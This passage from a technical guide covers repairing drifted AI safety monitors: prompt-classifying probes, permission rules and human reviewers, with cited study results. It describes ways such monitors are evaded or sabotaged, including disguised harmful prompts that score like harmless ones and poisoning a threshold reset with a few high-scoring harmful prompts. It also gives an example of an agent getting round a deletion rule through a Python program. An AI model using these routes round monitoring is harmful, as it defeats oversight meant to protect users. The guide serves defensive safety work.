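The drifted probe misses 441 harmful prompts a day, up from 260 at approval. The next table compares ways to reduce that number while the team works on a repair. It assumes that reviewers need 30 seconds per prompt and catch 80% of the harmful prompts they see. It also assumes that a second classifier would catch half of what the probe misses and flag 1% of harmless prompts, and that a fifth of harmful prompts arrive as file uploads. The times are rough guesses.

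| Measure | Speed | Additional harmful prompts stopped per day | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roll back the model | Minutes to hours, if the old version is ready | 156 | Loses the security fix |
| Lower the threshold to 1.91 and block what it flags | Minutes | 181 | About 7,600 more harmless prompts blocked |
| Send those extra flagged prompts to human reviewers | Hours to days | 145 | About 65 hours of review a day, and delays for users |
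| Add a second classifier | Days, or minutes if it is on standby | About 220 | About 10,000 more false alarms |
| Turn off file uploads | Minutes | Up to 88 | Users lose the feature, and attackers may paste text instead |
| Suspend the service | Minutes | 441 | Nobody can use the assistant |

Lowering the threshold is attractive here because the update lowered all scores by about the same amount. A threshold of 1.91 restores the original error rates, but the company still has to test it before treating it as a permanent fix. The second classifier's figure is less certain because, if both controls were trained on similar data, they may miss the same prompts, and the second would then catch fewer than half.

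Rolling back the model doesn't help against the disguised attack described in the previous section, because the old version has the same weakness. Lowering the threshold from 2.326 to 1.52 raises the number of harmful prompts caught from 745 to about 958 of 1,500, but only 27 of the 213 additional catches are disguised prompts. Recall reaches only 64%, and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%.

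At 6.4%, the probe sends about 64,000 harmless prompts a day to review. Reading all the flagged prompts would take about 540 hours a day, which would require 77 reviewers reading for seven hours each, compared with 13 at the original threshold. If the larger queue lowers the reviewers' recall from 80% to below 62%, they will stop fewer harmful prompts than they did before the company lowered the threshold.

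An update that makes a probe fail closed can create the same queue. The company then needs to reduce false alarms without letting much more harm through. It can raise the threshold, or have a second classifier re-examine flagged prompts before anyone blocks them, as Claude Code's auto mode does with actions.

The choice also depends on the kind of harm. A company might accept a few days of weaker fraud detection while it adds a second classifier, but immediately suspend a feature that gives detailed help with weapons.

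### Looking back at what passed

Interim measures only affect new prompts. If the company still has its logs, it can look for harmful prompts that got through before the alarm by re-scoring the week's traffic with the old model and threshold. This would flag about 54,000 prompts that had passed, about 1,270 of them harmful.

Reviewing all 54,000 prompts would take about 450 hours. A random sample of 5,000 would take 42 hours and yield about 116 harmful prompts, enough to estimate the total number of harmful prompts to within about 230. The team can also first review the highest-scoring prompts and those in the most dangerous categories, but it should leave those results out of the estimate because these prompts are more likely to be harmful.

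The model may still have refused some of the harmful prompts that passed. If it refused 90% of them, about 130 received an answer, and the team should read those replies first. The team may find accounts that repeatedly sought dangerous information, or users who mentioned suicide and never saw a crisis hotline.

Re-scoring won't find every harmful prompt that got through, because the old control missed 260 a day even when it worked as approved. If the company has deleted its logs, it can only estimate the additional misses by multiplying the loss of recall on its stored prompts by the estimated amount of harmful traffic. This estimate is crude when the set of prompts for each category is small. In Shire and Kim's attack experiments, such sets measured the loss to within a factor of 1.5 in only five of nine cases.

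### Buying labels before acting

Two methods published in 2026 use evidence about drift to choose a response automatically. Neither has a published test on safety controls for language models.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe a system called Drift2Act. It uses unlabelled signals, such as changes in a model's confidence, to estimate which kind of drift is under way. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent items and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate:

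upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(π² × *n*² / (6 × *δ*)) / (2 × *n*))

Here *n* is the number of labels and *δ* is the accepted chance that the true error rate ever exceeds the bound. If the bound is at or below a fixed limit, the system keeps running and may make a correction that takes few resources. If the bound is higher, the system hands cases to people and schedules a rollback, or retraining if a rollback is not possible.

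Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on tissue images from different hospitals, pictures of objects in different styles, artificially altered photographs and Amazon reviews. Labels arrived 50 time steps after the request. They counted a violation for every time step with an error rate above the 20% limit.

| Data | Violations with alarms but no action | Violations with Drift2Act minus the label check | Violations with full Drift2Act |
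| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital images | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Object pictures | 63 | 11 | 1 |
| Altered photographs | 52 | 8 | 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 41 | 6 | 0 |

The first column is a weak comparison, since a system that never acts cannot recover. The second column is more informative because it isolates the benefit of the label check. Handing cases to people also lowers the error rate, which then covers only the cases the system decides itself. The results do not include the share of cases it handed over.

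The published figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps from the start of the drift until the error rate is back within the limit. On the hospital images, the full system has a recovery time of 62 steps but no violations, when a recovery that long should involve at least 62 violations. Checking current errors before choosing an action is a sound principle, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

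The formula would work poorly when harm is rare. With *δ* at 5%, it requires about 170 labels that reveal no errors to show that the error rate is at most 20%. That limit would be too loose to help the example company, where a classifier that let everything through would be wrong on only 0.1% of prompts. The formula would require about 80 million labels to estimate the share of harmful prompts in passed traffic to within 0.05 percentage points. Bounds designed for rare events require far fewer, and the company could also measure recall directly on a sample of harmful prompts.

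### Recalibrating or retraining

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) propose drift-triggered reliability control, which chooses between recalibration and retraining. They tested it on 1.35 million loans, using a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed default rates without changing how the model ranks borrowers, while retraining can also change the ranking.

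Each year, the method measures how much the data have changed. After a small change, it does nothing. After a moderate change, it recalibrates the model if the calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual default rates) is too high. After a severe change, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if the calibration error is too high or the AUROC is too low.

Rahman and Tabassum compared four policies over nine years. They assumed that retraining costs five units and recalibration one. They measured volatility as the sum of the average yearly changes in AUROC and calibration error.

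| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered control | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Drift-triggered control retrained once and recalibrated twice. At the stated prices, those actions would cost 7 units, not the 12 that Rahman and Tabassum report, but both figures are far below the 45 units for yearly retraining. The method kept more than half of the gain in AUROC, but its calibration was only slightly better than with no updates. Its advantage in volatility is doubtful because the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift limits using the same nine years on which they report the results. A version with one fewer recalibration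 had almost the same AUROC and a lower calibration error (0.026).

Low volatility is also a questionable goal for a safety control, since a classifier that misses half of all harmful prompts every year has low volatility. A more dangerous weakness is that the rule takes no action after a small change in the data, however badly the model performs. The disguised attack changes only 0.05% of the example company's traffic, so the rule would probably do nothing while recall fell from 74% to 50%.

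## Repairing the control

The example company's probe has failed open since model 8.2 replaced model 8.1, and interim measures are limiting the harm. The company now has to choose a lasting repair. The table lists the options roughly from least to most expensive.

| Repair | What it changes | Data it needs | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-set the threshold | The threshold only | Harmless prompts, run through the new model | The probe separates harmful from harmless prompts less well than before |
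| Carry over the threshold's rank | The threshold only | Unlabelled traffic, with scores from both models | The share of harmful prompts changes |
| Re-estimate the feature averages | The scaling of the probe's inputs | Prompts with the same harmful share as the training data | The prompts come from live traffic, which is mostly harmless |
| Map new internal states back to old ones | An extra step before the probe | The same prompts' states from both models | The scores keep their order but not their spread |
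| Refit the probe | The probe's weights and threshold | Labelled prompts, run through the new model | The labelled prompts don't include the new harm |
| Fine-tune the classifier | The classifier's own weights | Several hundred new labels or more | The classifier starts to block too much |
| Rewrite the rule or retrain reviewers | The rule or the working conditions | Logged or planted actions | Agents phrase actions differently, and reviewers tire again |

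The first four repairs need no new labels and are suited to drift caused by a model update. They can't stop the disguised attack described earlier, because the disguised prompts score just like harmless ones.

### Re-setting the threshold

Suppose the company runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through model 8.2, and the probe's twelve highest scores are 2.86, 2.54, 2.37, 2.28, 2.20, 2.11, 2.05, 2.00, 1.96, 1.91, 1.88 and 1.85. The current threshold of 2.40 flags two of the prompts, or 0.2%. To flag 1%, the company sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, 1.91. Shire and Kim use the same rule, setting the threshold at the lowest score that flags at most 1% of the harmless set.

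The new threshold again depends on about ten scores, so the true false-positive rate will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%. If the prompts are a random sample of harmless traffic, the chance that the rate exceeds the company's 2% limit is below 1%. To be 97% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the company would have to use the fifth-highest score, 2.20, as the threshold, which would lower recall to 64%.

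In the nine cases of Shire and Kim's first phase, re-setting the threshold returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Re-setting worked equally well with the stored prompts and with fresh harmless ones. When they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, re-setting brought the rate to within a factor of two of the target in all nine cases.

Re-setting a probe's threshold does not always restore its old recall. The Mistral update described earlier doubled one probe's recall, but only because the probe also flagged far more harmless prompts. With the false-positive rate back at 1%, recall fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1%. On a second dataset, it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven cases, recall stayed close to its earlier value or rose.

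In the example, the update lowered the scores of harmless prompts by 0.42. The next table shows what happens if the scores of harmful prompts fell by different amounts.

| Fall in harmful prompts' scores | Recall at the new threshold of 1.91 | False-positive rate needed for 70% recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 0.70 | 64% | 1.5% |
| 1.00 | 52% | 3.1% |

In the middle row, the company can still meet its requirement by lowering the threshold to about 1.74. In the last row, no threshold gives 70% recall within the 2% limit, so the company has to change the probe itself. It can tell which row applies by scoring its stored harmful prompts.

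The harmless prompts must also resemble those used to set the original threshold. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous concurrent study in which resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only if the new prompts came from the same population as the original ones. A company whose users mostly discuss medicine, for example, shouldn't reset its threshold using a public collection of general questions.

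As a shortcut, a team can move the threshold by formula instead of counting scores. If the old threshold was 2.326 standard deviations above the harmless average, the team sets the new one 2.326 of the new standard deviations above the new average. Shire and Kim tried this on a different kind of detector, which scores a prompt by similarity. With Qwen2.5, recall fell to 0.3% or less at most of the layers they examined. With Mistral, the false-positive rate rose to 3 to 55 times its target. Counting the scores avoids this risk and takes no more data.

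### Repairs that use live traffic

A company without a trusted harmless set might use unlabelled traffic instead. It measures the share of traffic that scored above the old threshold on the old model, then picks the threshold that flags the same share on the new model. Shire and Kim call this quantile transfer. In their tests on samples of 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful, the method brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target.

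Adjusting the threshold to keep the flagged share constant works only if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. If more of the traffic is harmful, harmful prompts take up more of the highest scores, and the method raises the threshold.

| Harmful share after the update | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 21–32% |
| 25% | 4–7% |

At a harmful share of 5%, the false-positive rate also fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, so the probe would have seemed unusually precise while missing most of the harm.

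Small changes in the harmful share matter less when harm is rare. In the example company's traffic, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would lower recall from 74% to about 72%, while a rise to 2% would lower it to about 48%. The method therefore weakens the control most during a large attack. The company can keep the share fixed by running the same stored sample of traffic through both models, if its privacy rules let it keep the sample.

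Another repair adjusts the probe's inputs. Before a probe weighs the numbers in the model's internal states, it usually subtracts each number's average and divides by its standard deviation. The developer calculates these values on the training prompts, and updating the model can make them inaccurate. The team can re-estimate them on the new model without changing the probe's weights or threshold. Shire and Kim call this restandardisation.

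With the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, this brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. With live traffic that was only 1% harmful, the rate was 5 to 10 times its target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other. A purely harmless set caused the same problem. In eight of the nine cases, using either the live traffic or the harmless set was worse than doing nothing.

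The overshoot happens because the average is re-estimated on a different mix of prompts. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts has its zero point midway between the two groups. In mostly harmless traffic, the average is close to the centre of the harmless group, so re-estimating it raises the scores of harmless prompts to about where the midpoint used to be. In the example, the centres of the two groups are 2.97 apart, so every score would rise by about 1.46 and the false-positive rate would jump from 1% to about 19%, even if the model had not changed.

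### Contaminated reference data

Repairs that use unchecked reference data can fail if a few harmful prompts get into it. In Shire and Kim's poisoning experiment, described earlier, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts after a threshold re-set using 1,000 reference prompts, ten of which were high-scoring harmful prompts. In four of the nine cases, five such prompts were enough to lower recall by ten percentage points.

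The ten prompts use up all the flags that a 1% target allows. An attacker who can place such prompts generally needs to control a share of the set about equal to the target false-positive rate, so a stricter target makes the threshold reset easier to sabotage. At a target of 0.1%, one prompt in 1,000 would be enough.

Quantile transfer was slightly harder to poison. With 1% contamination, the probe still flagged 15% to 49% of harmful prompts, but with 2% it flagged less than 2%. Restandardisation on traffic did not lose ten points of recall until contamination reached 10% to 25%, but its results were already poor on clean traffic.

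Contamination can also be accidental. If ten ordinary harmful prompts got into the example company's set of 1,000, they would not all score near the top. The re-set would then lower recall from 74% to about 62%. This drop would break the requirement, but it could easily be mistaken for an effect of the update. A control that retrains on its own labels, like Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector, can similarly contaminate its training data.

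A company should know each reference item's source and date, who labelled it and who could have changed it. For a repair, it should prefer a reference set that it froze before the drift began. Live traffic is a riskier source because anyone who can send prompts can influence it. An attacker would need to send about 10,000 prompts a day to make up 1% of the example company's traffic, which is feasible with automated accounts.

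The company can also have a reviewer read the 50 highest-scoring prompts, which include the roughly ten whose scores determine the threshold. The reviewer would probably notice harmful prompts, and at 30 seconds per prompt the review would take 25 minutes. The company should then measure recall at the new threshold on a separate set of known harmful prompts. A recall of 1.7% would be obvious, unless the attacker could also alter that set.

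### Mapping new internal states back to old ones

Realignment leaves the old probe in place and converts the new model's internal states into a form the probe can read. The team runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, which gives an old and a new list of numbers for each prompt. It then fits a map that turns each new list into an approximation of the old one:

score = *w* · (*A* × *new state*) + *b*

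Here *A* is the map, and *w* and *b* are the old probe's weights and constant. The team needs the old model or its saved internal states. One map can serve every probe that reads the same layer, so realignment could save work for a company with many probes.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of probe and update. Of these, 111 had lost enough AUROC to need repair, and realignment repaired them all. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the gain came from real correspondences between the original and updated models.

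Shire and Kim got a less encouraging result with two kinds of map. A ridge map can stretch and mix the numbers, with a penalty that keeps its entries small. A Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect them, which preserves lengths and angles. They kept the old threshold and measured the false-positive rate.

| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 111 probes that had lost AUROC | 27 probes, none stale by Duan's criteria |
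| Test of success | Regains half of the lost AUROC, or ends above 0.70 | False-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of its target |
| Successes | 111 of 111 | Ridge 0 of 27, Procrustes 14 of 27 |

Both results can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose realignment restores the order perfectly but leaves all scores 15% closer to the harmless average. In the running example, the AUROC stays at 0.98, but the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.3% and recall falls from 74% to 59%. This probe needs no further repair by Duan's test, even though it fails the company's requirement.

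Duan also reports that no probe needed score calibration, the next step in the study's list of repairs, but AUROC could hardly have revealed such a need. The test is also lenient, because a probe that started at 0.95 counts as repaired at 0.71. The average recoveries were much better than that, so the leniency doesn't explain the success, but the success provides little information about the threshold.

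Ridge realignment can damage a working probe. In Shire and Kim's second phase, only three of the nine updates had changed a probe's false-positive rate by more than a factor of 1.5. After ridge realignment, all nine rates were off target by more than that. This may happen because the ridge penalty pulls the converted states towards their average. A map between lists of 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million entries, and 1,000 prompts are far too few to determine them without a strong penalty. This explanation is unconfirmed, because one of Shire and Kim's predictions about the spread of the realigned scores failed.

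The maps may also do better with different data. In a separate test, Shire and Kim fitted a ridge map on both harmful and harmless prompts, and it was not clearly worse than no repair for any of seven updates.

Realignment was hard to poison. High-scoring harmful prompts changed the realigned false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases. A company could therefore realign a probe that has lost AUROC, but it should then set a new threshold using clean harmless prompts passed through the same map. A probe that has kept its AUROC probably needs only a new threshold.

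### Refitting the probe

To refit a probe, the team runs labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the new model and trains new probe weights. If the company kept the original training prompts and the policy is unchanged, the old labels still apply, and the work is mostly computation and testing. The refitted probe needs a new threshold because its scores are on a new scale.

Duan's refitted probes regained almost all of the AUROC they had lost. In Shire and Kim's study, there was little AUROC to regain, and refitting changed it by a median of only 0.002. The problem was mainly the threshold, so refitting would have been a laborious way to fix it.

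When a company has labelled prompts, refitting may be safer than realignment. Shire and Kim describe another anonymous study, which followed probes through successive stages of training. Realignment closed much of the gap between the old probe and a refitted one, but the realigned probe sometimes performed worse than the refitted probe, or even worse than the old one.

Refitting the probe on old prompts doesn't help if the traffic has changed. To train the probe to detect the disguised attack, the company needs labelled examples of it, and only about one in 2,000 passed prompts is disguised. Finding 200 examples by random sampling would take about 400,000 labels. Reviewers can reduce this number by searching for prompts that have similar wording to the first few examples they find, or that come from the same accounts. They should keep some of the examples out of the training data to test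 the refitted probe.

### A repair ladder based on labelled audits

Sandoval and Topcu tested a sequence of repairs for a classifier that faces new kinds of harm. Their system, Regime-Conditional Verification, uses the two probes described earlier to estimate the chance that the classifier's "safe" or "unsafe" verdict is correct. If that estimate is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

Across three classifiers and two datasets, these reversals caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier had let through. The share of harmless items blocked fell by up to 5.3 percentage points in some cases and rose by up to 7.0 points in others.

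After an alarm, the system repairs the probes first and leaves the classifier unchanged. The team labels 300 recent items, refits the probes with them, and tests the result on another 300 labelled items. If the repair fails, the team labels 300 more items and tries again, up to four times. It fine-tunes the classifier only if all these attempts fail.

In 100 simulated episodes of drift, 79 of which ended with an accepted probe repair, the label costs were:

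| | Labels | Reviewing time at 30 seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 600 | 5 hours |
| Mean | 870 | 7 hours |
| Maximum | 1,500 | 12.5 hours |

Repairing the control took a median of 600 labels for fraud and violence, and 1,200 for disinformation. A language model supplied all the labels in the experiment. A company that used human labellers would pay more, especially if two people labelled each item.

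Repairs often brought little benefit. Accepted updates raised recall in 44 of the 79 episodes, left it unchanged in 27 and lowered it in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. Some probes were evidently close to the required standard before the repair, so the number of successful repairs overstates how much the new labels improved the probes.

More labels did not reliably help either. Sandoval and Topcu repeated the episodes and expanded each audit until the dataset ran out of suitable items. Thirteen episodes still had no successful repair after 1,817 to 3,720 labels. In those episodes, the median change in recall from the extra labels was zero.

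### The one fine-tuned classifier

Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier in one of those thirteen episodes, a disinformation campaign. The audits in that episode had used all 3,720 available labels, and recall was the same at the end as at the start. They trained a LoRA adapter on 480 of the labelled items, which took about six minutes on one graphics processor. They repeated the training with five random seeds to see how much the result varied.

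On a set of 3,420 items, fine-tuning raised the classifier's own recall by an average of 6.3 points, from 76.3% to 82.5%, but also raised the share of harmless items that were blocked from 4.7% to 7.5%. The standard for this episode, derived from performance before the drift, required recall of at least 76.05% and allowed at most 6.92% of harmless items to be blocked. The next table shows the results on the 2,820 items used to judge whether each version met that standard.

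| Version | Recall | Harmless items blocked | Meets the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 76.4% | 4.7% | Yes |
| Original classifier with refitted probes | 78.4% | 3.3% | Yes |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80.3–85.2% | 6.5–8.5% | 1 of 5 seeds |
| Fine-tuned classifier with refitted probes | 79.2% | 3.3% | 5 of 5 seeds |

The fine-tuned classifier blocked too many harmless items in four of the five runs. Fine-tuning had also changed the internal states that the correction probes read, so Sandoval and Topcu refitted the probes, using 300 of the labels that the episode's audits had already produced. Refitting fixed the over-blocking and made the runs more consistent, but lost some of the extra recall.

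In the second row, refitted probes on the original classifier also met the standard, which makes the case for fine-tuning much weaker. Their recall was only 0.8 points lower, well within the margin of error. This repair had failed an earlier test, but that test had only 300 items, too few to measure recall precisely. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the experiment does not show fine-tuning was necessary.

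Fine-tuning did little damage to verdicts on items unrelated to the campaign. Across 1,290 such items, each run made four to eight correct verdicts wrong and corrected three to eight wrong ones. This is reassuring, but it comes from a single episode. A company with its own classifier should run the same comparison, with and without fine-tuning, before it accepts the extra work.

### Rewriting rules and retraining reviewers

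Duan, Shire and Kim, and Sandoval and Topcu tested repairs only on classifiers and probes. The same approach can guide repairs to rules and human review, but their results don't show how well such repairs work.

A permission rule has no threshold to adjust, so the company has to change the rule's wording or scope. Suppose a rule protects a folder by blocking the command an agent usually uses to delete files, and an updated agent starts deleting them through a Python program. Adding that program to the rule restores protection until the agent finds a third method. A rule that denies the agent permission to delete anything in the folder blocks all three methods, but may also stop legitimate work.

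Before the new rule takes effect, the company can replay a few weeks of logged commands through both the old and new rules and read every command whose verdict changed. It should add dangerous commands to the replay, with several wordings of each, because the logs may contain few or none. If the drift came from a missing connection, as when the file-upload feature bypassed the prompt classifier, the company can connect the feature to the classifier without changing the classifier itself.

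Human reviewers may need better working conditions more than training. If a classifier has failed closed and flooded them with harmless requests, repairing it shortens their queue. Shorter sessions could also help, but preventing fatigue would not be enough, because the paid testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

Training would have to roughly quadruple the share of dangerous requests that reviewers catch to meet a 70% requirement. The company can measure the effect by planting dangerous requests before and after the training, and again a few months later, since reviewers may be unusually careful just after training. If the share they catch stays far below 70%, the company needs another control in front of the reviewers, such as an automatic classifier.

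## Accepting the new baseline and returning the control to service

Suppose the example company has reset its probe's threshold to 1.91, and recall on the stored prompts is back at 74%. The company can't rely on that figure yet, because the team used the same prompts to find the cause of the drift and to choose the repair. The probe must first pass an acceptance gate, a test with passing scores that the company sets in advance. Once it passes, the probe runs alongside the current controls without affecting users, then returns to service in stages. After that, the company records the new baseline and resets its drift monitor.

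### Pass marks and test items

The company should write down the pass marks before anyone scores the repaired probe. Otherwise, a team that sees a recall of 69% after weeks of work may decide that that is close enough to 70%.

The pass mark must be stricter than the requirement. A probe with a true recall of exactly 70% catches at least 700 of 1,000 harmful prompts in about half of all tests, and a slightly worse probe often does too. With the pass marks below, a control exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing each test. The last column gives the chance of passing for a probe that performs as the old one did at approval and also has 74% recall on current attacks.

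| Test | Requirement | Pass mark | Chance that a good probe passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall recall | At least 70% | 725 of 1,000 caught | 87% |
| Weapons recall | At least 60% | 164 of 250 caught | over 99% |
| Fraud recall | At least 60% | 288 of 450 caught | over 99% |
| Self-harm recall | At least 60% | 195 of 300 caught | 82% |
| Recall on current attacks | At least 70% | 582 of 800 caught | 80% |
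| False-positive rate | At most 2% | 83 or fewer of 5,000 flagged | over 99% |

A good probe passes all six tests only about 60% of the time. If the company doubles the number of harmful items and recalculates the pass marks, that chance rises to about 95%.

The gate has to cover both missed detections and false positives. A threshold of 1.0 would give the probe 94% recall, easily passing the overall recall test, but the probe would flag about 78,000 harmless prompts a day.

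None of the test items should have been used in the repair, and the repair team shouldn't see them. The company should collect current attacks from random audits that include traffic the probe passed, and also ask people to attack the repaired probe directly. If reviewers collected attacks only from prompts the probe had flagged, recall would look close to 100% however many others the probe missed.

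A good score doesn't guarantee that the control works in the full system. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) examines 18 cases in which harmful content did not reach a safety monitor, or the monitor's result did not reach the decision it was meant to affect. It proposes a "canary contract", a small test to run before and after a software change. For the example company, the test could send a known harmful prompt through the file-upload feature and check that the probe scores it and the assistant then blocks it. The same kind of test suits permission rules, which have no score to measure.

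### How reliable one published gate was

Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes of drift. A repair passed the gate if, compared with before the drift, recall had fallen by no more than five percentage points and the share of harmless items blocked had risen by no more than five. Repairs passed in 79 episodes under the normal label budget, and in 87 when the team could keep adding labels until the data ran out.

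Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 episodes. The unrepaired probes had a median recall of 79.2% in the episodes that passed and 70.6% in those that failed. Sandoval and Topcu report the passing standard for only one episode, a minimum recall of 76.05%. Many of the repaired probes would therefore probably have passed without repair.

Extra labels explain only part of the rise to 87. Of the 21 episodes that failed in the first experiment, 11 passed in the second, but five of these used no more labels than the first budget had allowed and passed with a different selection of items. Three episodes that had passed in the first experiment failed in the second.

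With only 300 labelled items, the gate's recall estimate also had a standard error of three to seven points. In the episode that led to fine-tuning, one such set contained 47 harmful items, so each item changed recall by 2.1 points. The refitted probes that passed on the larger set failed on this one by one item, catching 35 when they needed 36.

Suppose a recall test has a standard error of five points, and a repaired control's true recall is eight points below its baseline. With a tolerance of five points, the control should fail, but it passes if the test overestimates its recall by at least three points, or 0.6 standard errors. If the test's errors are normally distributed, this happens 27% of the time. The chance of passing at least once in four independent tests is 1 − 0.73⁴, or about 72%.

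| True change in recall | Passes one test | Passes at least once in four independent tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | over 99% |
| 5 points lower | 50% | 94% |
| 8 points lower | 27% | 72% |
| 10 points lower | 16% | 50% |
| 15 points lower | 2% | 9% |

Sandoval and Topcu scored up to four versions of a repair on the same 300 items, so the tests were not independent. If the versions were nearly identical, the chance of wrongly accepting the eight-point loss would stay close to 27%. The table also treats the baseline as exact. If the baseline has a standard error of five points, the chance for a single test rises from 27% to about 34%.

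The tolerance for over-blocking was lenient in a different way, because it was large relative to the original rate. In the fine-tuned episode, the original system blocked 1.92% of harmless items, so a five-point tolerance let that share rise to 6.92%, 3.6 times its old value. At the example company, the same tolerance would let false alarms rise from 10,000 a day to about 60,000. For rates this low, a limit set as a multiple of the old rate, or a fixed limit such as 2%, is safer.

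### Making a wrong approval less likely

A stricter pass mark alone cannot fix a gate with a standard error of five points. To give a control at the edge of the tolerance only a 5% chance of passing, the company would have to require a score about three points above the baseline, and an unchanged control would then pass only 26% of the time. The company needs more harmful items. With 1,000 of them, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and a control that is eight points worse passes a five-point tolerance about 2% of the time.

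Scoring the old and repaired controls on the same items also helps, because it shows whether the repair changed anything. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) proposes a related check for faults in an AI system's own behaviour. Developers switch the repair off and on again, and accept it only if the failure returns and then disappears. A company could do this in a test environment to confirm that the threshold change, rather than another change made in the same week, restored recall.

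Retesting on the same items causes a separate problem. A team that learns its exact score, or which prompts the probe missed, can adjust the next repair to fit those prompts. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied this problem for software such as medical devices, where new test data are expensive. With their methods, the developer learns only whether each version passed, and each test is made stricter to allow for the number of versions the developer might propose.

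When the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" from each test, four tests give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible versions, because the developer may respond differently to each history of results. The simplest correction divides the accepted 5% risk equally among all 15. A team that stops at its first pass needs a smaller correction, because it tests again only after a failure. There are then four possible versions, and each test can have a 1.25% risk.

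In the example, the simple correction raises the pass mark for overall recall from 725 to about 733, which lowers a good probe's chance of passing on any one try from 87% to 71%. Feng and colleagues consider this correction too strict when successive versions are similar or mostly good. They developed alternatives that reuse the risk allowance from successful tests. In their experiments, these alternatives approved more good updates while still limiting the risk of approving a bad one.

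### How repeated approval lowers the standard

A control can deteriorate even when the test is exact if each new result becomes the next standard. If a control starts with a recall of 90% and the company accepts any repair that is at most five points below the last baseline, recall could fall to 75% after three repairs.

| Repair | Recall | Compared with the last baseline | Compared with a fixed minimum of 85% |
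| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 85% | Passes | Passes |
| Second | 80% | Passes | Fails |
| Third | 75% | Passes | Fails |

After three approvals, the control misses 250 of every 1,000 harmful prompts, up from 100. A fixed requirement to catch at least 85% of harmful prompts stops the decline at the second repair.

In drug trials, drugs can get gradually worse over successive approvals because each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software that sorts patients into two groups. In one simulation, each proposed update worsened one of the two error rates by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25 points. The developer alternated which rate it worsened, so both eventually rose. In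 another, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then went through cycles of decline and improvement.

Each policy allowed a margin of five points. The table shows the final recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity.

| An update must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
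| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every earlier approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing updates only with the last version allowed the steady decline. Comparing them only with the first version prevented it, but in the second simulation the system lost some of the gains it had made since the start. Comparing each update with every earlier approved version worked well in both simulations.

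The strict policy depends on stable conditions. In another simulation, where the better of two versions changed from one period to the next, the strict policy ended with a recall of 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the first version. An AI company faces a similar difficulty when attacks change, so it should run earlier versions on current test items where it still can, instead of comparing a new score on new attacks with an old score on old ones.

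A fixed requirement guards against performance below a set level, and a comparison with earlier versions guards against a decline from those versions. A control whose recall fell from 90% to 71% would still meet the example company's 70% minimum. Feng and colleagues also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

In Sandoval and Topcu's successive campaigns, the recall of each accepted repair became the standard for the next one. Their rule would allow recall to fall 20 points over four repairs. Sampling error can also lower the standard. If an accepted repair scores four points below its true recall, the next minimum is four points too low. Their record of these experiments lists label costs and attack shares but not recall, so the size of any actual decline is unclear.

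### Changing the requirement

Re-baselining updates the record of what a control does without changing what the company requires of it. A company may have good reasons to change the requirement, for example if the harm has become more serious, the policy now covers new content, or another control now handles part of the task.

Suppose the company permanently adds a second classifier that catches half of the harmful prompts the probe misses. If the company lowers the probe's minimum recall from 70% to 60%, the two controls together still catch at least 80% of harmful prompts. That could be sensible if the company measures the combined recall and sets a requirement for it.

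Lowering the minimum to 65% because the repaired probe scored 66% is different, since the risk hasn't changed. The company should decide on a new requirement before it sees the repair's results, write down the reason, and then test the control against that requirement. If a repair has already failed, the company should keep that result on record. A change can also make the requirement stricter, as was needed after the Uber breach described earlier.

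### Running without effect, then returning in stages

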